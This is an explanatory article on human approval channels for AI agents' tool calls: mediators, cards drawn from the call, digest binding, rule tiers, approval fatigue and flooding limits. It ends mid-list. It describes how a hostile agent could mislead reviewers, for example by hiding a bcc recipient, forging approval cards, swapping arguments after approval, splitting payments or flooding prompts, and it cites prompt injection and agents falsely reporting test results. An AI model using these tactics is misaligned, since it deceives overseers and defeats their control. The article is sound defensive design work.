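# Human review and approval interfaces for actions taken by AI agents

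## What an approval channel is made of and what it must guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal on a user's behalf. Agents read and send email, edit files, run commands and make payments, all through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that contains the name of a tool, such as one that sends email, and its arguments, such as an address and a subject line. Many agents pause before a consequential call and ask a person to approve it. The approval channel is everything between the proposed action and its execution that lets a person inspect the action and decide whether to allow it.

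A model's error in a conversation usually stays on the screen as text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same error in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make a transfer that nobody intended. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that users cannot write a complete list of permitted actions in advance, because an agent takes on new sub-goals as it works and the safety of an action often depends on the user's own files and habits. Some decisions therefore have to wait until the agent is about to act.

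Wang and colleagues found run-time approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. Approval is therefore common, but users can't count on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a small test in which a server offered a tool that deletes notes, and several agent programs with default settings had to delete a note titled "old draft". Crush and Codex CLI, two coding agents that run in a terminal, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it stopped the deletion. Opencode and four developer kits deleted the note without asking when the server only attached an annotation to the tool. When the server instead required a confirmation flag in the call, the model set the flag itself, although the confirmation was meant to come from the user.

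### One request from proposal to execution

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) illustrates the parts of the channel with a small example. A user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their manager. The agent produces a four-argument call to the email tool and a sentence for the user: "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'."

| Field of the tool call | Value | Does the agent's sentence mention it? |
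|---|---|---|
| `to` | boss@example.test | Yes |
| `bcc` | collector@example.test | No |
| `subject` | Weekly report | Yes |
| `body` | the text of the report | Yes, as "report.txt" |

The sentence is true but leaves out one recipient, and the manager won't see that recipient either because `bcc` is a blind copy. An agent's narration is its own account of what it is doing or about to do. A user who sees only the narration can't find the second address.

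The call first reaches the mediator, which is trusted software outside the agent's control that holds the call, shows it to someone and enforces the answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary sequence without a mediator: a program gives the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, the program executes it, and the result goes back to the model. The mediator has to intercept every call after the model emits it and before the program executes it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, which means that the system checks each attempted access at the point of use instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. An agent that holds its own password for the mail server can bypass the mediator and send the report.

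The mediator then allows the call, refuses it or requests approval. To request approval, it needs an accurate copy of the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the complete call, including the tool name, the parameters, the people or records they refer to and a risk assessment. The system sends a request to the approver named in the tool's policy and suspends that line of the agent's work. It tells the agent that approval is pending, and the agent can work on other tasks. If the call is approved, the system restores the saved copy and continues from the exact point where it stopped, so that the parameters don't change in the meantime. If the call is refused, the agent receives the approver's reason.

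The request reaches the reviewer, who approves or refuses it. The reviewer is usually the user but can be a colleague with the right authority, and some deployed agents now send approval requests to a second language model. The reviewer sees an approval card, which displays one pending action. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built as a reference design, trusted code generates the card from the stored call. The card's title includes both email addresses, a line about risks gives the number of recipients, and the agent's sentence appears at the bottom in a box with a warning that it may be false.

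The last component is the executor, which holds the mail credentials and sends the email. In the same gateway, it runs the stored call and ignores anything the agent submits afterwards. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway rejects them and sends nothing.

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval channel can fail in what the person sees, what their device signs, or what finally runs. With an email, the approval card can omit the blind-copy recipient, the device can sign a different request from the one on the screen, or the agent can add the `bcc` field after the user has approved a complete and correct card.

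The agent may have left the second recipient out of its sentence by mistake. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how users can check the work of web agents, gives the example of a summary that reports a product meeting every condition although the agent never applied the right filters and missed a better option. An agent could similarly pick up an address from an old message thread and not mention it. The agent may also have been manipulated by an instruction to add the copy in some text it read, or it may be concealing the copy deliberately. The user gets the same sentence in every case, so a channel that relied on telling these cases apart would be of little use.

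### Integrity, confidentiality and authentication

In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data in transit. An approval channel needs integrity in both directions. The card the reviewer sees must match the call the agent proposed, and the call that runs must be the one shown on the card.

That is a narrower promise than it may sound. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets four conditions for an agent as a whole:

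- Its tools do only what they claim to do.
- Each action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flows into tool calls only where its origin permits.
- The agent's reasoning serves the user's aims.

An approval channel doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. It gives a person a chance to notice a breach that shows up in a tool call, but a breach of the first condition may not show up there. For example, if the email tool contained hidden code that copied every message to a stranger, the call would have no `bcc` field and the card would be accurate, but the report would still leak.

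Some checks can run before a person is asked to approve an action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the host program check, before any side effect, whether the call, its protected fields and its effects are all authorized for the same action. In the email example, the user's request authorizes the manager's address, but nothing authorizes the collector's.

For confidentiality, the review should not reveal the recipients or the report, which may be private, to anyone but the reviewer, who has to see the recipients and probably the report. The agent must not see anything that would let it approve its own request. In the reference gateway, the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and, later, the outcome. The text of the card and the data that the phone signs never pass through the agent.

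An approval channel must authenticate both parties, so that the mediator knows the answer came from the right person and that person knows the question came from the mediator. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study from 2026, in which a stranger changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the name and tone as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another case from the study, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the stranger who had requested the reset gave both confirmations.

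Even perfect authentication establishes only identity. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from authorization, which determines whether an action is allowed for a given task. An agent with a valid token for the user's mailbox is authenticated, but the user never delegated the blind copy to it.

### The trusted path and "what you see is what you sign"

Two older ideas cover much of what an approval channel needs. The first is the trusted path, which comes from operating-system security in the 1980s. It protects against a program that draws an exact copy of the login screen and keeps the password the user types into it. Users can't detect the copy by looking carefully, because any program can draw any picture. A trusted path is a connection between the user and the trusted core of the system that only those two can open and that no other software can imitate or alter. Windows NT, for example,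 reserved the key combination Ctrl-Alt-Del for this purpose. Pressing it got the user past any third-party program to the system's real login prompt.

An agent can fake an approval request in its chat window, just as a program can fake a login screen, because the agent writes the text there. The request can look the same whether the mediator or the agent composed it. A trusted path for approvals must show requests somewhere the agent cannot write, such as on a page that the mediator sends directly to the user's phone, or in a dialog that the surrounding program displays and the agent cannot click.

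The second idea is about what the person sees at the end of that path. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's own Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen with coining the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998 for digital signatures. A digital signature covers a string of bits, but the signer sees a document rendered from those bits. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) made it a basic requirement that a signing system display all the data the user is about to sign, in a form the user can perceive and understand. Ordinary document formats can fail this requirement in two ways described in the paper. A file can contain white text on a white background, so that people sign words they have never seen, or it can contain a small program that shows different content at different times.

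His remedy was to separate content from presentation. The document holds only structured data, and a stylesheet signed by a trusted authority determines how that type of data appears on a given screen. For example, a ministry might publish a format and stylesheet for sales contracts, so that whoever writes a contract chooses its terms but not their appearance. Trusted rendering applies the same division to agents. The agent supplies the arguments for a tool call, and trusted code produces the approval card from the real call, so the agent doesn't control how the arguments appear.

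The slogan has had critics, and one objection is worth taking seriously. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call it "intrinsically wrong", because nobody ever sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. They put a comparison in its place. Let *doc* be the signed bits, F_S the chain of transformations that turns them into what the signer sees, and F_V the chain that turns them into what a later reader sees. The requirement is then

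F_S(*doc*) ≡ F_V(*doc*),

where ≡ stands for sameness of meaning, at any later time and on any machine. The two displays needn't look alike. An order sent by fax stays valid although the print comes out worse, provided that it is complete and unambiguous.

A reviewer and the software that carries out an agent's action can interpret that action differently. For example, a mail server treats an address in the `bcc` field as a recipient. An approval card that listed the address under "other options" would show every character of the call but wouldn't tell the reviewer that the email will go to that address.

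Both ideas depend on the machine they run on. Scheibelhofer's system needs trustworthy hardware, software and operating system. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that the integrity of a general-purpose computer is so hard to assess that signing documents on one is in principle untrustworthy. An agent that can run commands on the user's laptop makes the problem worse, because the suspect software is already on the machine and has permission to change things.

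### What to assume about the agent

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of a system the designer trusts. Approvals complicate this because the agent that needs permission often also presents the request to the reviewer.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems. In ten, the threat model treats the agent as well-meaning but fallible: it may invent things, or it may be misled by prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Six systems, including some of those ten, treat third-party tools as the adversary, and only one treats the company that provides the agent that way. Another six have no stated threat model.

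Prompt injection works because an agent receives instructions and data through the same input. Chen and colleagues observe that this input can mix the user's wishes with harmless page content, deceptive prompts and text under an attacker's control. In one variant of the deletion test above, the tool for listing notes returned the titles followed by an instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. Surapani and colleagues classify this kind of attack as a form of the confused deputy, a long-standing problem in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. The outsider who wants the weekly report, for example, has no access to the mailbox and must go through the agent, which does.

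Kodathala and colleagues assume the agent is fully hostile. It chooses every tool call and every word of narration. It can retry, flood the user with requests, split one large action into small ones, swap arguments after approval, replay old approvals and impersonate the owner wherever it can write. Its reach includes its memory and context, every tool it can invoke, every surface it can read or write (including the chat with the user), the computer it runs on and any credential stored there. They treat the mediator's separate host and the user's phone, with its signing hardware, as trusted and outside that reach. They assume the user is honest but may be inattentive.

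Assuming that the agent is deceptive is too pessimistic for most real agents, but it is sensible when designing an approval channel, because a channel that withstands deception will also handle mistakes such as a wrong address.

The assumption makes it easy to sort the common ways of asking for approval. In the simplest, the agent writes "Shall I send the report to your manager?" in the chat and waits for a yes. The agent wrote the question, and anyone who can write in that chat can answer it. A better-looking version sends a card to the user's phone, with text that the agent supplied. The tap now comes from the user, but the user is approving a description that leaves out the blind copy. The second address appears only when the mediator generates the card from the call. When Kodathala and colleagues gave the email example to 15 current language models acting as reviewers, all 15 approved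 the agent's description and refused the mediator's card. They didn't test people, so the result doesn't show how often a human reader would notice.

### Seven requirements

*Approve What, Exactly?* starts its list of requirements from two-step login. A second factor, such as a code on a phone, helps because it is kept where someone who steals the password cannot reach it. If the user types both the password and the code into the same fraudulent page, they amount to one factor. European payment rules from 2018 also require the code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and to become invalid if either changes. For agents, this means that someone who takes over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and that the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs.

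The formal version assumes an honest user and any efficient attacker who controls whatever the agent can reach and nothing more. Except with negligible probability, the user must have approved every action that runs, or approved a standing grant that covers it (an approval for later similar actions within stated limits). An approval fails the test if the attacker can read a valid answer, forge one, give the answer through a channel that the agent can use, influence the display other than through the call itself or a region marked as untrusted, use the approval for a different action, or use it twice.

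Kodathala and colleagues break the criterion down into seven properties:

1. Nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval.
2. The action that runs is the action that the person approved, down to the last argument.
3. Each approval expires, and it permits at most one execution.
4. Trusted code draws the card from the tool call, confines the agent's own words to a marked region and never draws the same card for two different actions.
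5. An outsider who has only the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed this approval.
6. A standing grant covers only what the user agreed to, for a fixed number of uses and a fixed time.
7. An agent cannot obtain approval by sheer volume of requests.

The second property, binding, relies on a digest. This is a short value computed from a standardised record of the call, and it changes if anything in the record changes. The fifth property relies on a passkey, a signing key that the person's device holds and uses after a fingerprint, face or PIN check.

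These properties are separate, and having only some of them can make a system more misleading. Suppose the phone card shows the agent's text, and the mediator correctly binds the approval to the real call. The user reads that an email will go to one recipient and taps to approve, but the system now holds a valid signature from the user's own device over an email to two recipients. The fifth property shows that the device signed the call. It shows that the user saw what the device signed only if the page that drew the card showed the call accurately.

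Kodathala and colleagues drew up this list and also built the gateway that satisfies it, so the gateway's good marks are unsurprising. However, the elements on the list are older and more widely shared than the list itself. The group claims no new cryptography and credits earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, with already binding an approval to a digest of the action.

### What a sound channel still lets through

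Even when all seven properties hold, the report can still go to the wrong person. The card shows collector@example.test in its title, and the user mistakes it for the company's archive address and approves. For this reason, Kodathala and colleagues call their criterion necessary but not sufficient. Their threat model excludes a person who knowingly approves a truthfully displayed harmful action, leaks through reading that the policy allows, actions that bypass the mediator, and a compromised phone.

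Sometimes no single card shows the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers actions that are acceptable in isolation but complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the user has told the agent never to let salary figures leave the finance folder, but an earlier step, harmless in itself, merged a salary table into the weekly report. The card for the email is correct in every field and lists the manager as the only recipient, yet approving it breaks the user's rule. A reviewer could discover this from a full log of the agent's steps, but only by reconstructing the sequence.

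Users may also approve a card without reading it. Wang and colleagues rate run-time approval as strong on security because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent, yet in the same passage they describe users turning into "OK-button machines". A single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file, command and network call. The strong rating seems to me hard to reconcile with this behaviour, unless it assumes an attentive reader. In 2001, Scheibelhofer considered forcing signers to view every part of a document before they could sign, but noted that a boss with a stack of papers from an assistant does not want to read the same documents again every time. He suggested that the requirement might be relaxed, so that signers must be able to read everything but need not do so.

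## Deciding which actions wait for a person

Every approval request takes some of the reviewer's attention, and longer tasks produce more requests. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *When Should Users Check?* that long agent tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. A user who weighed every step would gain little from handing over the task, and as tasks grow longer, approving every action becomes impossible. People therefore have to review actions at selected points, which should be chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are. Users can check an agent less often as it proves reliable, which is safer than giving it wide freedom at the start.

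### Where in the work a person can look

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of oversight:

- A priori control: the developer sets limits before handing over the task, such as a list of files that the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning: the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer often cuts the task into small pieces that are easy to test.
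- Real-time monitoring: the developer follows the agent's log or reasoning while it works and stops it if something looks wrong.
- Post hoc review: the developer checks and corrects the finished result.

Approval of a single action comes between planning and monitoring, when the agent has chosen the action but not yet taken it. The weekly report with the hidden blind copy shows how much the timing of the user's review matters.

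| When the user looks | What the user does | Does this stop the blind copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work, by setting limits | Allows email only to a list of named colleagues | Yes, without any question to the user |
| Before the work, by approving a plan | Approves "email the report to my manager" | No, because the plan doesn't list the arguments of the call |
| At the action | Reads a card that shows both addresses | Yes, if the user notices the second one |
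| During the work | Sees the email appear in the log | Hardly ever, because sending takes a moment |
| Afterwards | Finds the second address in the sent folder | No, but the user can prevent the next one |

Limits look best in this table, but setting them requires foresight. Some of the developers maintained detailed limits, while one said he used the default mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model. Even when asked to approve each action, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching ones.

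Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and they relied on rough cues such as an unusually long run. One developer said redirecting an agent mid-task seldom worked, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The researchers suspect that close monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all 17 were frequent users, so other people may behave differently.

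In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published measurements of how agent use changes as users gain experience. Experienced users let the agent proceed without individual approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. The agents paused to check in more often on complex tasks. The higher rate of interruptions is consistent with the interviews, because a user can interrupt on a rough cue without watching continuously. It also means that a drop in approvals is poor evidence that users have stopped supervising.

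Developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Code suits this kind of review because a change can stay in a draft until the developer accepts it. An email or a payment has no such draft stage unless the mediator creates one by holding the call. Even with code, the review was laborious because the developers had to reread the code after each correction in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

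### Sorting actions into tiers

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also run, but a person receives a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway, before the agent can execute anything.

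Reversibility matters most because it determines whether a later review can repair the damage. A command that is harmless in a folder that keeps old versions can be disastrous in one that doesn't. Cost is the easiest property to turn into a rule, since a payment has an amount. The recipient matters because the user loses control of an action once it reaches other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets a model approve all his own coding work but switches back to manual review when the agent comments on another team's code.

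Data sensitivity and novelty are the last two factors in deciding whether an action should wait for a person. In 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that participants set their firmest limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task's intended scope. They were more comfortable with low-risk, clearly bounded access. An action is novel when the user has no earlier experience to rely on, such as a first email to an address.

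The following illustrative rule table combines the AWS tiers with triggers from the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built. The mediator compares the stored call with every rule and applies the strictest matching result.

| Rule | The call... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only reads files in the task's folder | Runs |
| 2 | edits a file that keeps its earlier versions | Runs, and the user gets a notice |
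| 3 | emails a known recipient, or pays a known payee up to 50 USD | Runs, and the user gets a notice |
| 4 | includes a recipient, account or web address that is new for this user | Waits for approval |
| 5 | pays more than 50 USD | Waits for approval |
| 6 | deletes something permanently | Waits for approval |
| 7 | sends material from a folder marked private | Waits for approval |
| 8 | would bring the last ten minutes above five actions other than reading, or above 200 USD | Waits for approval, even under a standing grant |
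| 9 | fits none of the rules above | Waits for approval |

If the agent sends the weekly report only to the manager, who is a known recipient, rule 3 applies and the email goes out with a notice. If the agent adds collector@example.test as a blind copy, rule 4 also applies and the call waits. To catch this, the mediator must test every address in the call, as the gateway does, and not just the one in the `to` field. If the report came from a folder marked private, rule 7 would hold the email even without the second address.

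Rule 3 is more lenient than AWS's scheme because it lets some emails go out without approval, and nobody can recall an email once it has arrived. A stricter table would hold every email and produce many more cards. Whoever writes the rules has to weigh the risk against the number of cards for each kind of action, and a payroll department will need a different table from a programmer's prototype.

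The rules also work only if the mediator has the right information. Rule 7 fails if nobody has marked the folder, or if the mediator can't tell where the text of the email came from. An extra rule that let an action through when the user had asked for it directly would be unreliable in many systems, because the mediator learns about the user's request only from the agent. In one scenario that Kodathala and colleagues simulated, an agent wrote to its memory without approval by claiming that a user had asked for the entry. Their gateway shows the claimed origin of a call on the card as unverified, and they don't count it as a defence.

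An action that waits for approval also needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For an irreversible action, the safe default is refusal. If silence counted as approval, an agent could get an action approved by waiting to ask until the user was asleep.

### Why single actions are the wrong unit for some limits

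Rule 5 is easy to evade on its own. An agent can move 225 USD without a card by making five payments of 45 USD, each below the threshold. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated this kind of splitting, it succeeded every time without a limit on totals and never with one. Rule 8 uses their default limit, which applies across all of a user's actions other than reading. Under the rule table, the first four payments go through, for a total of 180 USD. The fifth waits because it would bring the total to 225 USD.

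A limit on totals caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. The agent has already spent 180 USD by the time the user sees a card, and it could make four such payments in every ten-minute period, which comes to almost 26,000 USD a day. A short window catches bursts, so a system that handles money also needs daily or monthly limits. Totals matter for things other than money too. For example, sending one customer record may be harmless, but sending ten thousand amounts to copying the database.

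A limit on combined actions also requires a record of earlier ones. Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user can sign a budget for later purchases. The budget limits total spending only if the company deploying the protocol records earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that each fit within the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

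### Habituation and approval fatigue

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and Salerno and colleagues cite studies that found it with security dialogs long before agents existed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the same problem with agents, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve.

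Fatigue also leads users to abandon approval altogether. By default, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers turned off all the checks instead. A policy that holds every action for approval can therefore leave users less protected than one that holds a few, if it leads them to turn off the checks.

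The approval rate is the most often cited evidence of fatigue. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported Anthropic data showing that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The announcement argues for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, but it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

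An approval rate can't show by itself whether people read the prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that looked odd. A careless reviewer might refuse 30 harmless prompts at random and approve all 10 harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts. To tell them apart, someone has to know which prompts were harmful, for instance by planting some.

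Anthropic ran a test with dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarised the results, human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because they measure how often testers missed dangerous commands. Part of the drop could still come from differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Fatigue also can't explain why testers blocked so few dangerous commands early in a session.

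Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. If users only agreed out of habit, they would accept plans too. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The difference still favours having people review plans, provided that the mediator also checks the calls that follow, because the plan for the weekly report would have looked fine to a reviewer.

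### What happens with fewer prompts

If attention runs out, asking less often should make each answer better. Kodathala and colleagues tested this idea with simulated reviewers, in sessions of ten tasks. They assumed that every prompt in a session makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. Under their central assumption about how quickly this happens, they compared three policies:

| Policy | Attack success per session |
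|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 0.35 |
| Ask about nothing | 0.62 |
| Ask only about amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

The selective policy does slightly better than asking about everything, but the two fail differently. Of its 0.31, 0.25 came from actions it allowed without a prompt and only 0.06 from attacks that got past the reviewer. The policy kept the simulated reviewer alert, but gaps in its rules cancelled most of the benefit. Better rules could close some of those gaps, whereas a designer can do little about a tired reviewer except send fewer cards.

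I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 0.35 and 0.31, because the fatigue model is an assumption and the ranking of the policies changes with its settings. Kodathala and colleagues present the comparison as a sensitivity test and draw the modest conclusion that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

### Flooding, and what limits can do about it

A hostile agent can deliberately tire reviewers by sending many approval requests. Attackers already do this with two-step login, triggering prompts on a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. This is easier for an agent because users expect it to ask for approval. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in five, and each decision is independent, an agent that sends three harmful requests has a 49% chance of getting at least one approved. With ten requests, the chance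 rises to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues limits requests in four ways. It allows at most one pending card per session and three per user across all sessions. It accepts at most six calls per minute from each session. It merges identical retries into one request so that the user doesn't see the same card repeatedly. It locks the requester out after three refusals.

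These limits reduced the success of flooding in simulation from 1.00 to between 0.45 and 0.60. That is still poor, and close to what one would calculate for three cards, because each card that gets through gives an imperfect reviewer another chance to make a mistake. The limit across sessions didn't help because the simulated attack stayed within one session.

Merging is also limited because it catches only identical requests. If an agent can't delete a folder with one command, it may try another that has the same effect, and the user gets a new card. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission system let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who could refuse "any deletion of this folder" would answer once, but the mediator would have to recognise other ways of deleting it.

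Few developers get even simple limits on pending approval requests by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven software kits for building agents, and none of them capped or slowed these requests. In five of the kits, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals at once.

### Standing grants

A standing grant lets the agent take similar actions without asking again, so the user doesn't need to see an approval card for every routine email. The danger is that the grant may define "similar" too broadly. If the user approves emailing a report to the manager and the grant covers "sending email", the agent can send anything to anyone.

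In the gateway, trusted code builds the grant from the approved call, and the agent has no part in it. The grant fixes every argument to its approved value, except a few that it explicitly leaves open. An amount can vary up to a cap, and free text up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The grant also has limits on uses, time and the total, and it works for only one tool in one session.

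Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to stretch earlier permission to cover a new recipient. For a reviewer who reads the main fields of a card but sometimes misses a difference, the grant option reduced the attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00. For a careless reviewer, who approves three cards in ten without reading them, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70. One careless tap on a grant also approves all its later uses. The option is therefore most dangerous for reviewers who are tired of cards, who are also the most likely to want it.

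It is risky for a system to offer or create a grant because the user has approved the same thing many times. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that uses developers' decisions to learn when an agent should ask for further input. If a developer had stopped reading before making those decisions, such a system could learn to ask less just when the developer was paying the least attention. Plan rejections and written feedback would be better to learn from, because both take some thought.

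### When to check a long task

Most of the rules so far concern permission for a particular action, but users also need to know whether a long task is still on track, even if no step is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three agents on five tasks that included travel booking and document processing. Seven disliked seeing only the final result. When the result was wrong, they usually went through the history from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the remaining steps.

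Checking after every step avoids the search but takes time even when nothing has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a calculation. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes at step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = c_j + P_ij · V(j) + Σ Q_im · [D_im + f_m + R_mj + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms have the following meanings:

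- c_j is the time the user needs for the check at step j.
- P_ij is the probability that every step after i, up to and including j, is correct.
- Q_im is the probability that the first mistake occurs at step m.
- D_im is the time the user needs to inspect the steps after i until the mistake at m appears.
- f_m is the time needed to explain the correction.
- R_mj is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
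- V(k) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the work up to step k is correct.

If each step has a 90% chance of being correct, all ten steps in a sequence are correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Suppose the user verified step 10, the next check is at step 16, and the first mistake was at step 12. The user has to inspect two steps, and the agent has to redo five. The program works backwards from the end of the task and, at each point, chooses the next check that gives the lowest expected time. In a five-step example where the agent is least reliable at the start, the program places checks close together early on. After the check at step 3, the next one is at the end.

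The program can also revise the estimated reliability of a step as the agent succeeds or fails. A good record then leads to fewer checks, which formalizes the idea of earned freedom. This approach suits an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a hostile agent could behave well until the checks became less frequent.

Zhou and colleagues tested their calculated schedule of intermediate checks with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They simulated the agent to keep its speed and accuracy constant, and took its errors from failures of real agents. People finished 13.54% faster on average with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The study compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the calculated schedule is better than a simple rule such as a check every five steps.

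The model also assumes that a check reveals any error and that the agent can repair it. The first assumption failed in five of the 40 trials in the earlier study, when people missed an existing mistake. The second fails for any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. An agent that books a trip could follow the schedule while it compares flights and fills in forms, but it would still have to wait for approval before paying, even if the next scheduled check were ten steps away.

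## Producing the description that the reviewer reads

Once the mediator holds an action, something has to turn the action into a description that a person can judge. In many systems the agent does this, so it writes the text on which the reviewer will judge it. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the problem with a formula. Let *a* be the pending action and θ(*a*) its real parameters, such as the recipient and the amount. Let ℓ be a label from a web page and *m* some text that the model wrote. An ordinary confirmation shows the description

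σ = f(ℓ, *m*).

An attacker who influences ℓ or *m* can make σ look harmless whatever θ(*a*) is. A sound confirmation shows

σ = g(θ(*a*), *I*),

where *I* is the instruction that the user typed. Trusted rendering means building g. The difficulty lies in finding the real parameters and in getting them onto the screen without distortion.

### Narration, labels and the tool call

The text on an approval card can come from three sources.

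| Source | In the email example | Who can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | The agent's sentence about sending the report to the manager | The agent, or anyone who has manipulated it |
| Labels from a web page or tool | A button marked "Send", or a tool's description of itself | Whoever wrote the page or the tool |
| The tool call | The addresses, subject and body that the mail server will receive | Nobody, without also changing the email |

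The tool call is reliable only as a record of what will happen. The agent still chooses the email's subject line, so it could write "Approved by the legal department" when that is false, and the card would show that subject exactly as it will be sent.

Labels are easy to mistake for trusted text because they look like part of the program. Many browser agents read a page as a numbered list of controls, whose names come from text the page's author wrote. Irshad and colleagues built a page whose only visible button is labelled "Save draft" but transfers 5,000 to a stranger's account when clicked. If an agent reports "I am about to click Save draft", its description of the action is wrong even though it quotes the label correctly.

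An agent's account of its actions can also be wrong when nobody is attacking, even about an action it has just finished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their file access. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as invented test results. People publish such reports when something has gone badly, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misdescribe their work in general.

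In a 2025 disclosure, the security company Checkmarx named the deliberate forgery of approval requests "Lies-in-the-Loop". The companies that received the disclosure classed the problem as outside their threat models. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) lists the main variants. The agent can give a harmful command a harmless summary, push the harmful part out of view with padding, or encode the command so that even an exact copy is unreadable. It can also swap the action after approval, which no display can prevent.

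The weekly report shows what changes when trusted code renders the card. The right-hand column is modeled on the card from the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built.

| Part of the card | Narrated card | Card drawn from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Approval request | SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test" |
| Warning | None | 2 recipients |
| Details | Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'. | `arg.to`, `arg.bcc`, `arg.subject` and `arg.body`, each with its exact value |
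| The agent's own words | The whole description | A closed box at the bottom, marked as untrusted |

### The Verifiable Action Card

Drawing a card from a call is fairly easy when the call has named fields. A browser agent may only propose to click control number 12, and the effect of that click depends on the page. The Verifiable Action Card recovers the effect in five steps:

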